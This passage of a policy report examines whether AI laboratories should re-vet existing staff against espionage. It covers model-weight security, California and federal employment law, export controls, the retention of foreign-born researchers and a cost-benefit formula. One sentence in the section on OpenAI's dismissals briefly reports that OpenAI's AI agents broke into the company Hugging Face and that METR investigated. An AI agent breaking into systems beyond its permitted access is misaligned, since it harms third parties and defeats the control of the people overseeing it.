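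*AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 selected experts, seems to lean towards technical protection. The experts ranked hardware that protects weights and code while in use fourth in importance. Better background checks were not in the top ten for importance but came tenth for cost-effectiveness. However, Gekker and several co-authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and the experts are not a representative sample of the field.

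### Ideas in people's heads

The same connection that takes six months to carry the weights could carry a page of text in a fraction of a second, or an employee could just remember the page. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable advances in AI are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Stealing a method can be worth more than stealing a model, because a thief with enough computers and engineers can use the method to improve every later model.

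Dual authorisation can control the copying of files, but it has little effect here because nobody can require a second signature before a researcher talks to a friend. The best available limit is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their scheme and tighten it at each level from 2 to 5. They acknowledge that the higher levels would change how a laboratory works, since researchers learn from one another's results.

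Compartments also work poorly on grandfathered staff. A researcher who spent three years with access to a shared code repository and open meetings already knows what the new compartments are meant to hide. The laboratory can keep them away from future work, and what they know will gradually lose value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, two-year-old methods would need roughly eight times as much computing power as current ones. But some advances, such as the transformer, stay valuable much longer.

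An internal AI tool that can read every project, such as a coding assistant, may also undermine the compartments by revealing one team's work to an employee on another. The developer therefore has to give the tool no more access than the person using it has, and to log what people ask it. The logs can also be useful evidence if an employee comes under suspicion.

A developer therefore has to trust people with its ideas, and many more people have access to those ideas than can move the weights. In the invented laboratory, 50 people can move the weights, but 1,500 work at level 3 or above. Interviewing the 1,200 at level 3 as well would take the same six investigators another 400 working days, or more than a year and a half.

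Even perfect vetting would leave much of this risk in place. The 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were especially worried about employees who reveal information by accident, in casual conversation or in a conference talk. Those employees are loyal and should pass any loyalty check, so training them to notice when a stranger is trying to get information from them would do more good than interviewing their referees.

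## What employment law allows

An AI developer that re-vets its staff is a private employer, with much weaker investigative powers than a government has over clearance holders. An American clearance holder answers a questionnaire on which lying is a crime, agrees to searches of police and intelligence files, and must keep cooperating to keep the clearance. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) it required only that the government's questions to contract staff be reasonable.

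California law restricts how an employer gets information more than it restricts whom the employer can dismiss. A company cannot search the FBI's files, but in California, as in most of the United States, it can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason.

### Consent and the right to a copy

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a report on someone from an outside agency. According to the text on the government's GovInfo site, the employer must first tell the person about the report in a document that contains nothing else, and get their written permission.

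California's Civil Code also contains the *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* (ICRAA). According to the law firm Seyfarth's guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), federal law uses the term "investigative" only for reports based on interviews with people such as neighbours and associates, whereas ICRAA covers information from any source. ICRAA could therefore apply to a search of company registers for an undeclared business.

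The employer must tell the employee that the report will cover their character, reputation, personal characteristics and "mode of living". According to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, the employer must also give the purpose, the nature and scope of the investigation, and the agency's contact details, and explain that the employee can inspect the agency's file. The consent form needs a box the employee can tick to request a copy of the report (Seyfarth, *Cal-Peculiarities*, 2024).

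An employee who sues individually over a mistake can recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater. If 300 employees won separate claims over the same faulty form, the company would owe at least $3 million, plus legal fees.

Continuous vetting is also harder under the California rule. Federal regulators let an employer get consent once for reports throughout a person's employment. A bill before the California Legislature (2019) stated in its findings that state law works differently, and proposed amending ICRAA to allow one-time consent to ongoing reports. An employer that wants yearly reports from an agency would be safest asking for consent each year, which gives a spy notice before each check.

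The duties to disclose, get consent and provide a copy don't apply if the employer orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing or misconduct, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. This exemption is little help in re-vetting grandfathered staff, because a company that checks everyone isn't acting on suspicion of a particular person.

A company could also use its own investigators, since the main duties concern reports from outside agencies. If an employer collects public records itself, such as court files, ICRAA still requires it to give the employee a copy, usually within seven days, unless the employee has waived it. That rule does not cover interviews with colleagues by the company's security team, but California's constitutional right to privacy still applies to them because it binds private employers as well as the state.

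### Criminal records, money and health

California's Labor Code bars employers from seeking or using records of arrests that did not lead to a conviction, though they may ask about a case still awaiting trial. Automated arrest alerts, a large part of the government's continuous vetting, would therefore be of limited use to a laboratory in California.

Under the state's Fair Chance Act, an employer can use convictions but must weigh how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. If it then means to turn the person down, it must send them the record and allow at least five business days for a reply before deciding. The law was written mainly for applicants, but in 2023 state regulations extended it to existing employees whose criminal history an employer reviews because of a change in policy, a description that closely fits grandfathered staff. ICRAA also generally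 bars agencies from reporting convictions more than seven years old, so a first check on a long-serving employee may not cover the years before they were hired.

The Labor Code also bars credit reports for most jobs. One exception covers people with access to trade secrets. That would probably include the custodians of model weights and many researchers, but not the whole company. The employer's notice must state which exception the employer relies on, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

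Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can ask current employees about their health only if the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A laboratory that handles anthrax could probably justify psychiatric questions more easily than one that handles code. A private employer that adapts the government's security questionnaire therefore has to leave out or narrow several sections.

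### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test, and from dismissing or disciplining anyone for refusing one. A laboratory therefore could not legally copy the FBI's tests of its "top 500 managers".

The Act has an exception for investigations of a specific loss, explicitly including industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must reasonably suspect that the employee was involved and explain that suspicion in writing. Even then, the employer cannot dismiss someone for failing or refusing the test unless it has other evidence. California separately bars employers from demanding a polygraph test, so employees there can refuse one even when the exception applies.

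The Act exempts government tests and lets federal agencies test the employees of Defense Department contractors as part of counterintelligence work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). If those agreements make the companies contractors under the Act, the government could probably test their staff in ways the companies cannot. Given the National Research Council's findings on screening, the companies may lose little by being unable to run these tests themselves.

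### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by national origin. An employer that interviewed only its Chinese-born engineers, or dismissed Iranians for contacts it accepted in Canadians, would be at serious risk of breaking it. Asking everyone in posts of the same grade about foreign contacts is much safer, though an employer can still discriminate in how it judges the answers.

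Title VII's national-security exception protects an employer that rejects or dismisses someone who has not met a security requirement for the post, but only if the requirement is part of a programme under a federal statute or executive order. A company's private vetting standard doesn't qualify, however strict. A laboratory whose custodians held government clearances would therefore have this defence, but one that followed the SL5 Standard on its own initiative would not.

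A separate rule in the Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It does not protect people on temporary work visas, but they can still complain of discrimination by national origin. An employer can limit a job by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

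### When showing something counts as exporting it

Export law imposes one such requirement. Lawyers call the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee a "deemed export" to that person's country. Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026) warns technology employers that routine workplace access can require a licence even if nothing leaves the country.

Suppose a German and a Chinese engineer, both on work visas, join a project that uses controlled technology. Some licence exceptions cover partner countries, so the employer may be able to show the technology to the German without a licence. No comparable exception covers China, so the employer has to keep the Chinese engineer off the work while it applies for a licence. The law therefore requires the employer to treat two equally qualified colleagues differently because of nationality, which would normally invite a discrimination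 claim.

Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. They can approve the application on condition that the employer follows a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who can see what. Khawam and Schnabel say such plans are standard among chip makers and defence contractors, and want AI laboratories to adopt them. A laboratory's plan would have to require logging of a model's prompts and outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

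Arms export rules are stricter. Officials have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, and a laboratory can't always predict whether a model's answer will count as weapons data. Khawam and Schnabel expect laboratories will have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw out such answers.

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic showed that the government can suddenly extend these controls to a whole model. According to Khawam and Schnabel, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

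Export law is still a poor substitute for vetting. It generally treats permanent residents like citizens, so it would have placed no special limit on Abdulrahman Alfozan, a green card holder at OpenAI. It also gives no reason to exclude a Chinese-born American citizen. An employer that excludes one in the name of export compliance goes beyond what the law requires and can't use it to justify the discrimination.

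### The argument over California's disclosure rule

In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that ICRAA in effect stops companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities defend against economic espionage. He said a company has no way to know that a new employee is drawing a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. In his view, an assessment of such ties is "not something that should be shared" with the candidate.

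He asked Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, terms the government normally applies to companies. He also wanted mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

Lyons has a real point about giving the employee a copy of the report. A spy could learn what to hide next time from a report that lists a hidden company in Shenzhen and explains how the investigators found it. The copy could also expose a colleague who spoke in confidence. But his word "prevents" is too strong. ICRAA lets an employer run the check if it tells the employee and gets consent, and drops those duties if the employer already suspects misconduct. A company can bring more cases under that exemption by requiring staff to declare outside jobs and foreign funding. Hiding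 a second salary then becomes misconduct, and evidence of it justifies a confidential investigation.

Under Khawam and Schnabel's narrower proposal, Congress would override only the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar laws, and only for defined sensitive jobs in AI. Most employees at a laboratory would keep their current rights.

Even the narrow version would leave a problem, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also normally requires an employer to give someone a copy of an agency's report, and a summary of their rights, before acting against them because of it. The Act has its own exception for investigations of suspected misconduct, but that too fits mass re-vetting badly. Congress lets federal agencies keep more secret when they decide on access to classified information, and it would have to decide whether private laboratories should be allowed to do the same.

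The main argument for keeping the protections is that vetting reports can contain errors. Records get attached to the wrong person, and Lino Di Maria's report contained mistakes. Nearly everyone flagged in a mass re-check will be loyal, so most of the people who ask for a copy will be trying to correct a mistake or explain something innocent, and they can't do either without seeing the report. California's legislature justified ICRAA by the need for agencies to act with "fairness, impartiality, and a respect for the consumer's right to privacy".

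A better compromise would be to delay the employee's copy of the report instead of abolishing it. For the most sensitive posts, Congress could let an employer withhold the report for a fixed period while it investigates, and permanently remove only what would identify a source. The employee would still see the substance before losing a job. This wouldn't satisfy an investigator who wants to watch a suspect for years, but a private company probably shouldn't be doing that.

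None of the main proposals before Congress in late 2026 would settle the matter. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026) would have the Defense Secretary give AI contractors voluntary guidance on vetting, but it does not override state law. The Senate bill that The Vanguard USA described would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report their vetting policies and recertify the information at least every 90 days.

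The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI developers, would originally have overridden some state laws, but only those on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of its sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Their win probably makes a broad override of California's employee protections less likely.

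### Refusing the check or failing it

If a Californian employee refuses consent, the employer can't order the report. But neither the federal Act nor ICRAA guarantees that the employee keeps their access or job. Employment without a fixed term is "at will", so either side can end it at any time, subject to contracts and to laws against discrimination and retaliation. A laboratory can generally dismiss someone who refuses a lawful check, or move them to a less sensitive post, but it can't do either because someone refuses a polygraph test.

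Consent given under threat of dismissal isn't very free, and an employee who joined before the check existed never agreed to it as a condition of the job. If an employee refuses the check, the fairest approach is probably to restrict their access first and dismiss them only if no suitable post exists.

If a report turns up something serious, the employer has to follow the notice rules, and the Fair Chance procedure where a conviction is involved. It doesn't have to prove espionage or hold a hearing like the one the High Court required for Di Maria. Lyons wants Congress to make it a crime to knowingly take money from designated espionage organisations, partly to give companies a "hook" for dismissing members of foreign talent programmes. At-will employers can usually dismiss these members already, particularly for breaking a rule on outside work, so a criminal ban would mainly give employers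 more confidence in court.

A foreign employee who is dismissed can also lose the right to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, the common visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave, which is very little time to contest a mistaken report.

### Staff in Britain and the European Union

A British employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss an employee who has served the qualifying period. This is two years, falling to six months in January 2027, so most grandfathered staff will have this protection. Failing a new check could count as a fair reason if the post really needs it, but a tribunal would ask whether the employer investigated properly, listened to the employee and considered another post. A tribunal must reject an unfair dismissal claim if the employer shows that it acted to safeguard national security.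 A company would struggle to use this defence if its real aim was to protect trade secrets.

Under British and EU data protection law, an employee's consent to vetting is rarely valid because they can't freely refuse their employer. The employer needs another legal basis, usually its legitimate interests, and must show that the check is necessary and proportionate. This is easier to show for someone who can copy model weights than for a receptionist. Employees can also request their personal data, subject to exceptions, and a laboratory's staff in London or Dublin would keep that right even if California's ICRAA were overridden.

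Criminal-record checks are narrower too. Most British employers can get only a basic certificate, which leaves out convictions the law treats as spent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets private employers process conviction data only where EU or national law authorises it, so a check that is routine in one member state may be illegal in another.

Germany has some of the strongest protections. If staff have elected a works council, the employer needs its agreement to use personnel questionnaires or software that can monitor employees. German courts allow dismissal on strong suspicion without proof, but the employer must first investigate and hear the employee's side.

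American export rules can conflict with these laws. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, and complying with an American regulation isn't automatically a defence. A London laboratory that excluded a Chinese engineer to comply with American rules could face a discrimination claim, but admitting the engineer could break American law. The American arms export rules partly resolve this conflict by allowing some transfers if the employer screens people for substantive contacts with certain countries instead of rejecting them by nationality.

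## What re-vetting costs in trust and retention

American employment law lets a laboratory re-vet its staff fairly freely, but they can just as easily leave, and rivals compete to hire them. Many also have the kinds of foreign ties covered by vetting questionnaires. A laboratory that re-vets its staff could therefore lose some of its best people, nearly all of them loyal.

### Who works on AI in the United States

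*Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. CSET listed the 100 researchers at American institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. The lists overlapped and included 217 people in total. Fifty of them came from China, 14 from India, ten from the United Kingdom and nine from Taiwan.

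These 217 people are not much like the staff of an AI developer. About 74% worked mainly at universities, and most were late in their careers or had retired. The "foreign-educated" category is also broad, since it would include an American with one degree from Oxford.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) uses a different sample, researchers with papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It treats the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. By that measure, China produced 47% of these researchers worldwide, up from 29% in 2019. Among those working in the United States, 38% were of Chinese origin and 37% of American origin, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

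AI companies do not publish such figures for their own staff, but partial information occasionally becomes public. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

If a laboratory's researchers resembled MacroPolo's sample, more than a third would have studied in China, and most of those would presumably have family there. Questions about relatives and travel would be much more demanding for them than for their colleagues, even if everyone filled in the same re-vetting form.

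### Whether they stay

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year, over a period that included a pandemic, visa restrictions and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists.

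Employers should treat this number with caution because Sheehan and Zhuang counted only people who left American institutions altogether. A researcher who left Google for an American competitor would count as having stayed. The sample is also small, and a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with American ones.

The United States may be having more trouble attracting new people. A study by the research centre Carnegie China found that the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The study covered 10,280 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Of those with a first degree from China, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022,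 according to *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) on the Greek technology site InfoCom.

Yet the share of researchers working in the United States who have Chinese first degrees also rose, by four percentage points. Both can be true because China is producing so many more researchers. American laboratories therefore increasingly depend on the group most likely to feel that re-vetting is aimed at them. The figures may also not yet reflect recent events. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* points out that many of these researchers chose America years ago, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts to research funding.

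The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. This is good evidence that the United States attracts AI researchers, but an employer cannot use it to work out how many of its staff will leave in a given year.

Chinese companies are trying to recruit China-born staff back from American firms, and a clumsy re-vetting programme would make that easier. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes Allen Sun, a headhunter from Beijing who booked a trip to California as soon as Meta announced layoffs. He looks for China-born staff at companies such as Meta, Google, Anthropic and Amazon, and some of his clients let him match or beat their American pay. Some of those who returned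 said that being Chinese had made it harder to reach leadership roles in the United States.

### What happened after the China Initiative

The closest large-scale evidence on suspicion and retention comes from universities. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET (2026). In many cases, the scientist had allegedly failed to declare ties to Chinese institutions. Staff have to declare the same kind of ties on a re-vetting form.

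In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. They also traced scientists' affiliations through published papers and found a steady rise in the number moving back to China. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them.

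The gap between Xie's 61% and Sheehan and Zhuang's 13 out of 100 suggests that many people who think about leaving don't leave, although the two groups are not the same. A company's vetting team also can't send anyone to prison. But a professor who leaves gives up tenure and a laboratory, while a sought-after AI researcher can probably find another job within weeks, so a much milder provocation might be enough to make the researcher leave.

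The most transferable finding is that most of the scientists surveyed felt unsafe, even though only dozens of people faced charges. If a laboratory wrongly suspends two Chinese engineers, the other several hundred will hear about it. Some academics told C4ISRNET they fear automated vetting could have the same result. David Cattler, who ran the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency until September 2025, said such tools should help human analysts "assess context and intent", not replace them.

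### What monitoring does to staff

Psychologists have studied workplace monitoring mostly in ordinary jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and some evidence that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more open and less invasive.

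The effects are small. In another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2022), Siegel, König and Lazar found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that monitoring would account for only about 1% of the variation in stress between workers.

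Monitoring can also increase misconduct. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2021) first surveyed employees and found that those under surveillance were more likely to break workplace rules. Since employers might simply be watching people they already distrust, the researchers then ran an experiment. They gave about 200 people a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under surveillance. The monitored half cheated more. Thiel and colleagues argue that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among those who thought they were being treated fairly.

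There is also good evidence that monitoring staff can benefit a business. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by waiting staff. Theft the software could identify fell by 22%, and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because staff who could no longer steal put more effort into selling.

None of this research applies very well to AI laboratories. Most of it concerns checks on how hard people work, whereas a laboratory wants to know who is copying its files. Cheating on a paid task is also very different from espionage. The restaurant study is closer, because its software looked for specific suspicious transactions, much as an alert for bulk copying would. But a trained agent would take more care than a thieving waiter. The research gives a laboratory reason to expect monitoring to cause some irritation and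 stress, but not mass resignations.

### Why one researcher left Anthropic

Direct evidence from the laboratories is scarce. One of the few researchers to publish his reasons for leaving is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in September 2025. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.) *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025) attributes about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly an announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He could not explain the other 60% because most of it involved confidential information.

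Yao does not mention vetting, so his case is not direct evidence of how it affects trust or retention. He also thought that most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement. But his post suggests that the way a company talks about a country can help drive out an employee who comes from it, even if nobody has questioned that person's loyalty. A laboratory that announces its re-vetting as a defence against China would run the same risk. It could just as truthfully say that several governments and many criminals want what it has.

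Yao left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and so stayed in American AI. The damage to a company's reputation could spread further. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who wrote that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI widely. Liu works for a competitor and was writing about who should control the technology, so his post is only weak evidence about recruitment.

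### OpenAI's three dismissals

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for how they handled sensitive information. Around the same time, the company found a recorder behind its conference-room television, but nothing reported by mid-October linked the two events, according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a news aggregator.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He said that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing,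 and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the researchers' letter, as reported by Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

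The three published that letter on 8 October. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and that the company's communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of a press leak and said that when Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, she told an executive. They also asked OpenAI not to use the affair as a pretext to abandon its outside auditors.

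OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not say what the breach was. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported the company's explanation that it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

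Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have had solid evidence that it could not publish without exposing other people or more secrets, or the researchers may have done what their managers had always encouraged. The uncertainty is a problem for their colleagues, who don't know which conversations could get them fired.

### Security checks and critics

Staff might reasonably fear that a company could use re-vetting to get rid of people it finds inconvenient. Security cases give an employer an unusually good excuse for keeping its reasons secret. A critic who talks to auditors, regulators or journalists can also look a lot like a leaker. A vetting file contains debts, affairs and old mistakes, so a manager who wants to remove someone could probably find a reason in it.

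The government's treatment of J. Robert Oppenheimer is the best-known precedent. OpenAI staff could also point to the company's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for controlling very powerful AI, and it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. He had also shared his memo warning about China with some board members after the 2023 break-in, as the Reuters report on NDTV describes. His case shows that even someone who wanted tighter security could be accused of leaking, though not that OpenAI dismissed him for the warning.

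This kind of fear would weaken security as well as morale, because staff are less likely to report a worry about a colleague if they think the security team acts on behalf of anyone who is annoyed with them. They may also stop reporting their own slips, as Wang says she did with the email.

A laboratory can reduce the risk of vetting being used for retaliation by writing down in advance which outside organisations staff may talk to and what they may share. It can bar managers from reading vetting files, and bar the vetting team from asking about an employee's views on safety or company policy. The board could also receive a yearly count of people who lost access, including how many had recently raised a formal concern. Someone should have to explain a high count, even though it wouldn't prove retaliation.

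### What exemption costs

Exempting existing staff has drawbacks too. Suppose a laboratory hires an engineer to look after its model weights and asks her for ten years of addresses, her bank debts and the names of her foreign friends. A colleague who does the same job has never had to answer these questions. The new engineer may well conclude that the company distrusts newcomers, or that the check is for show. If most new hires are foreign and most existing staff are American, the exemption could also look like discrimination based on nationality.

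A theft would also destroy trust, probably more quickly than a questionnaire would. If Abdulrahman Alfozan recorded meetings at OpenAI, as prosecutors allege, everyone who spoke freely in them now has reason to be more careful. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly because it attracts staff and helps them come up with ideas. Such a culture depends on colleagues being trustworthy, and a company that discovers a spy may end it hurriedly, with less thought for fairness than it would have given a year earlier.

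Not all employees dislike security, and some of OpenAI's staff spent years asking for more of it. A laboratory that considers only the employees who might leave because of re-vetting will overlook those who might leave because nobody is taking the threat seriously. There is no good count of either group.

### What makes a check acceptable

Research on fair procedure suggests that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think their employer reached it fairly. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that researchers still use: a fair procedure treats people consistently, keeps out bias, uses accurate information, lets people correct mistakes, takes account of those it affects and meets basic ethical standards.

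*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) tested how much an explanation matters when employees are treated worse. A manufacturer had to cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, managers explained the reasons fully and with obvious regret. At the other, they only announced the cut briefly. Theft rose at both plants, but by much more at the second, and stayed steady at a third plant with no pay cut. Each approach was used at only one plant, so other differences between the plants could have contributed. The thefts were also ordinary ones, so a good explanation would presumably have no effect on a foreign agent, though it could still keep a loyal employee from becoming resentful.

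Consistency in re-vetting means asking everyone in the same grade of post the same questions, including executives. Accuracy is harder, and scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories objected most to the polygraph's inaccuracy. A researcher who works with statistics will probably accept a check of documents and outside jobs more readily than a test with so many false positives. Speed also matters, as the experience of the CIA officers known as "ghosts" showed.

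Staff may accept a polite, well-explained check even if it catches no one, and those who like the procedure may trust its results too much.

### A break-even test

A laboratory can compare these costs with the benefits in one line. Re-vetting pays if

h × d × L > N × (r × C + V)

On the left, h is the expected number of hostile staff in the group, d is the chance that the check stops one of them, and L is the loss averted each time it does. On the right, N is the number of people checked, r is the added departure rate (the share who leave because of the check), C is the cost of a departure and V is the cost of a check.

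The table applies the test to the hypothetical laboratory of 5,000 people, first to all staff and then to the 50 custodians, who can copy the model weights. Every figure is invented, including the assumed rate of one hostile employee in 1,000. The custodians get a deeper check, which costs more and annoys a larger share of them, and they are harder to replace.

| | All staff | Staff with access to weights |
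|---|---|---|
| People checked (N) | 5,000 | 50 |
| Expected hostile staff (h) | 5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of stopping one (d) | 10% | 20% |
| Loss averted (L) | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Added departure rate (r) | 1% | 2% |
| Cost of a departure (C) | $1 million | $3 million |
| Cost of a check (V) | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected benefit | $25 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost | $60 million | $4 million |

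On these numbers, checking everyone loses $35 million, while checking only the custodians gains $6 million. Most of the difference comes from the loss averted, because an average employee can do far less damage than someone who can steal the weights.

Departures account for most of the cost in both columns, including $50 million of the $60 million for all staff. Re-vetting all 5,000 staff would break even only if no more than 15 of them (0.3%) left because of it. Re-vetting only the 50 custodians would break even if three of them (6%) left. This makes a strong case for a deep check of the custodians and a light check of all staff, such as confirming identity documents, which hardly anyone would resign over.

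Nobody has measured r at an AI developer, but Sheehan and Zhuang's figures give a rough scale. If suspicion had caused all 13 departures they found, it would have added about 2.3 percentage points a year to the departure rate among researchers of Chinese origin, and presumably less among everyone else. That figure leaves out people who, like Yao, moved to another American employer. A laboratory could get a better estimate by re-vetting a small group first and comparing its resignations with those of similar teams, although in a group of 50, one extra departure would raise the rate by 2 percentage points.

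The damage from a departure also depends on where the person goes. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, describes the competition between countries for AI researchers as largely zero-sum, so a researcher who moves to China is a loss for the country they leave and a gain for China. A company might count only the cost of hiring a replacement, whereas a government would count both the loss and China's gain.

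The formula has no separate term for false positives. If a loyal custodian wrongly loses access because of the check, the laboratory loses much of that person's work even if they don't resign, so it should count false positives under r. One such mistake among the 50 would add $3 million to the expected cost and cancel half the expected gain.

The base rate of hostile custodians matters even more. If one custodian in 10,000 is hostile instead of one in 1,000, the expected benefit of checking them falls to $1 million, which is less than the check costs. The break-even point is one in 2,500. A laboratory cannot determine from the available evidence whether its own rate is above or below that, so the decision depends largely on how much it would pay to insure against a theft that may never happen.
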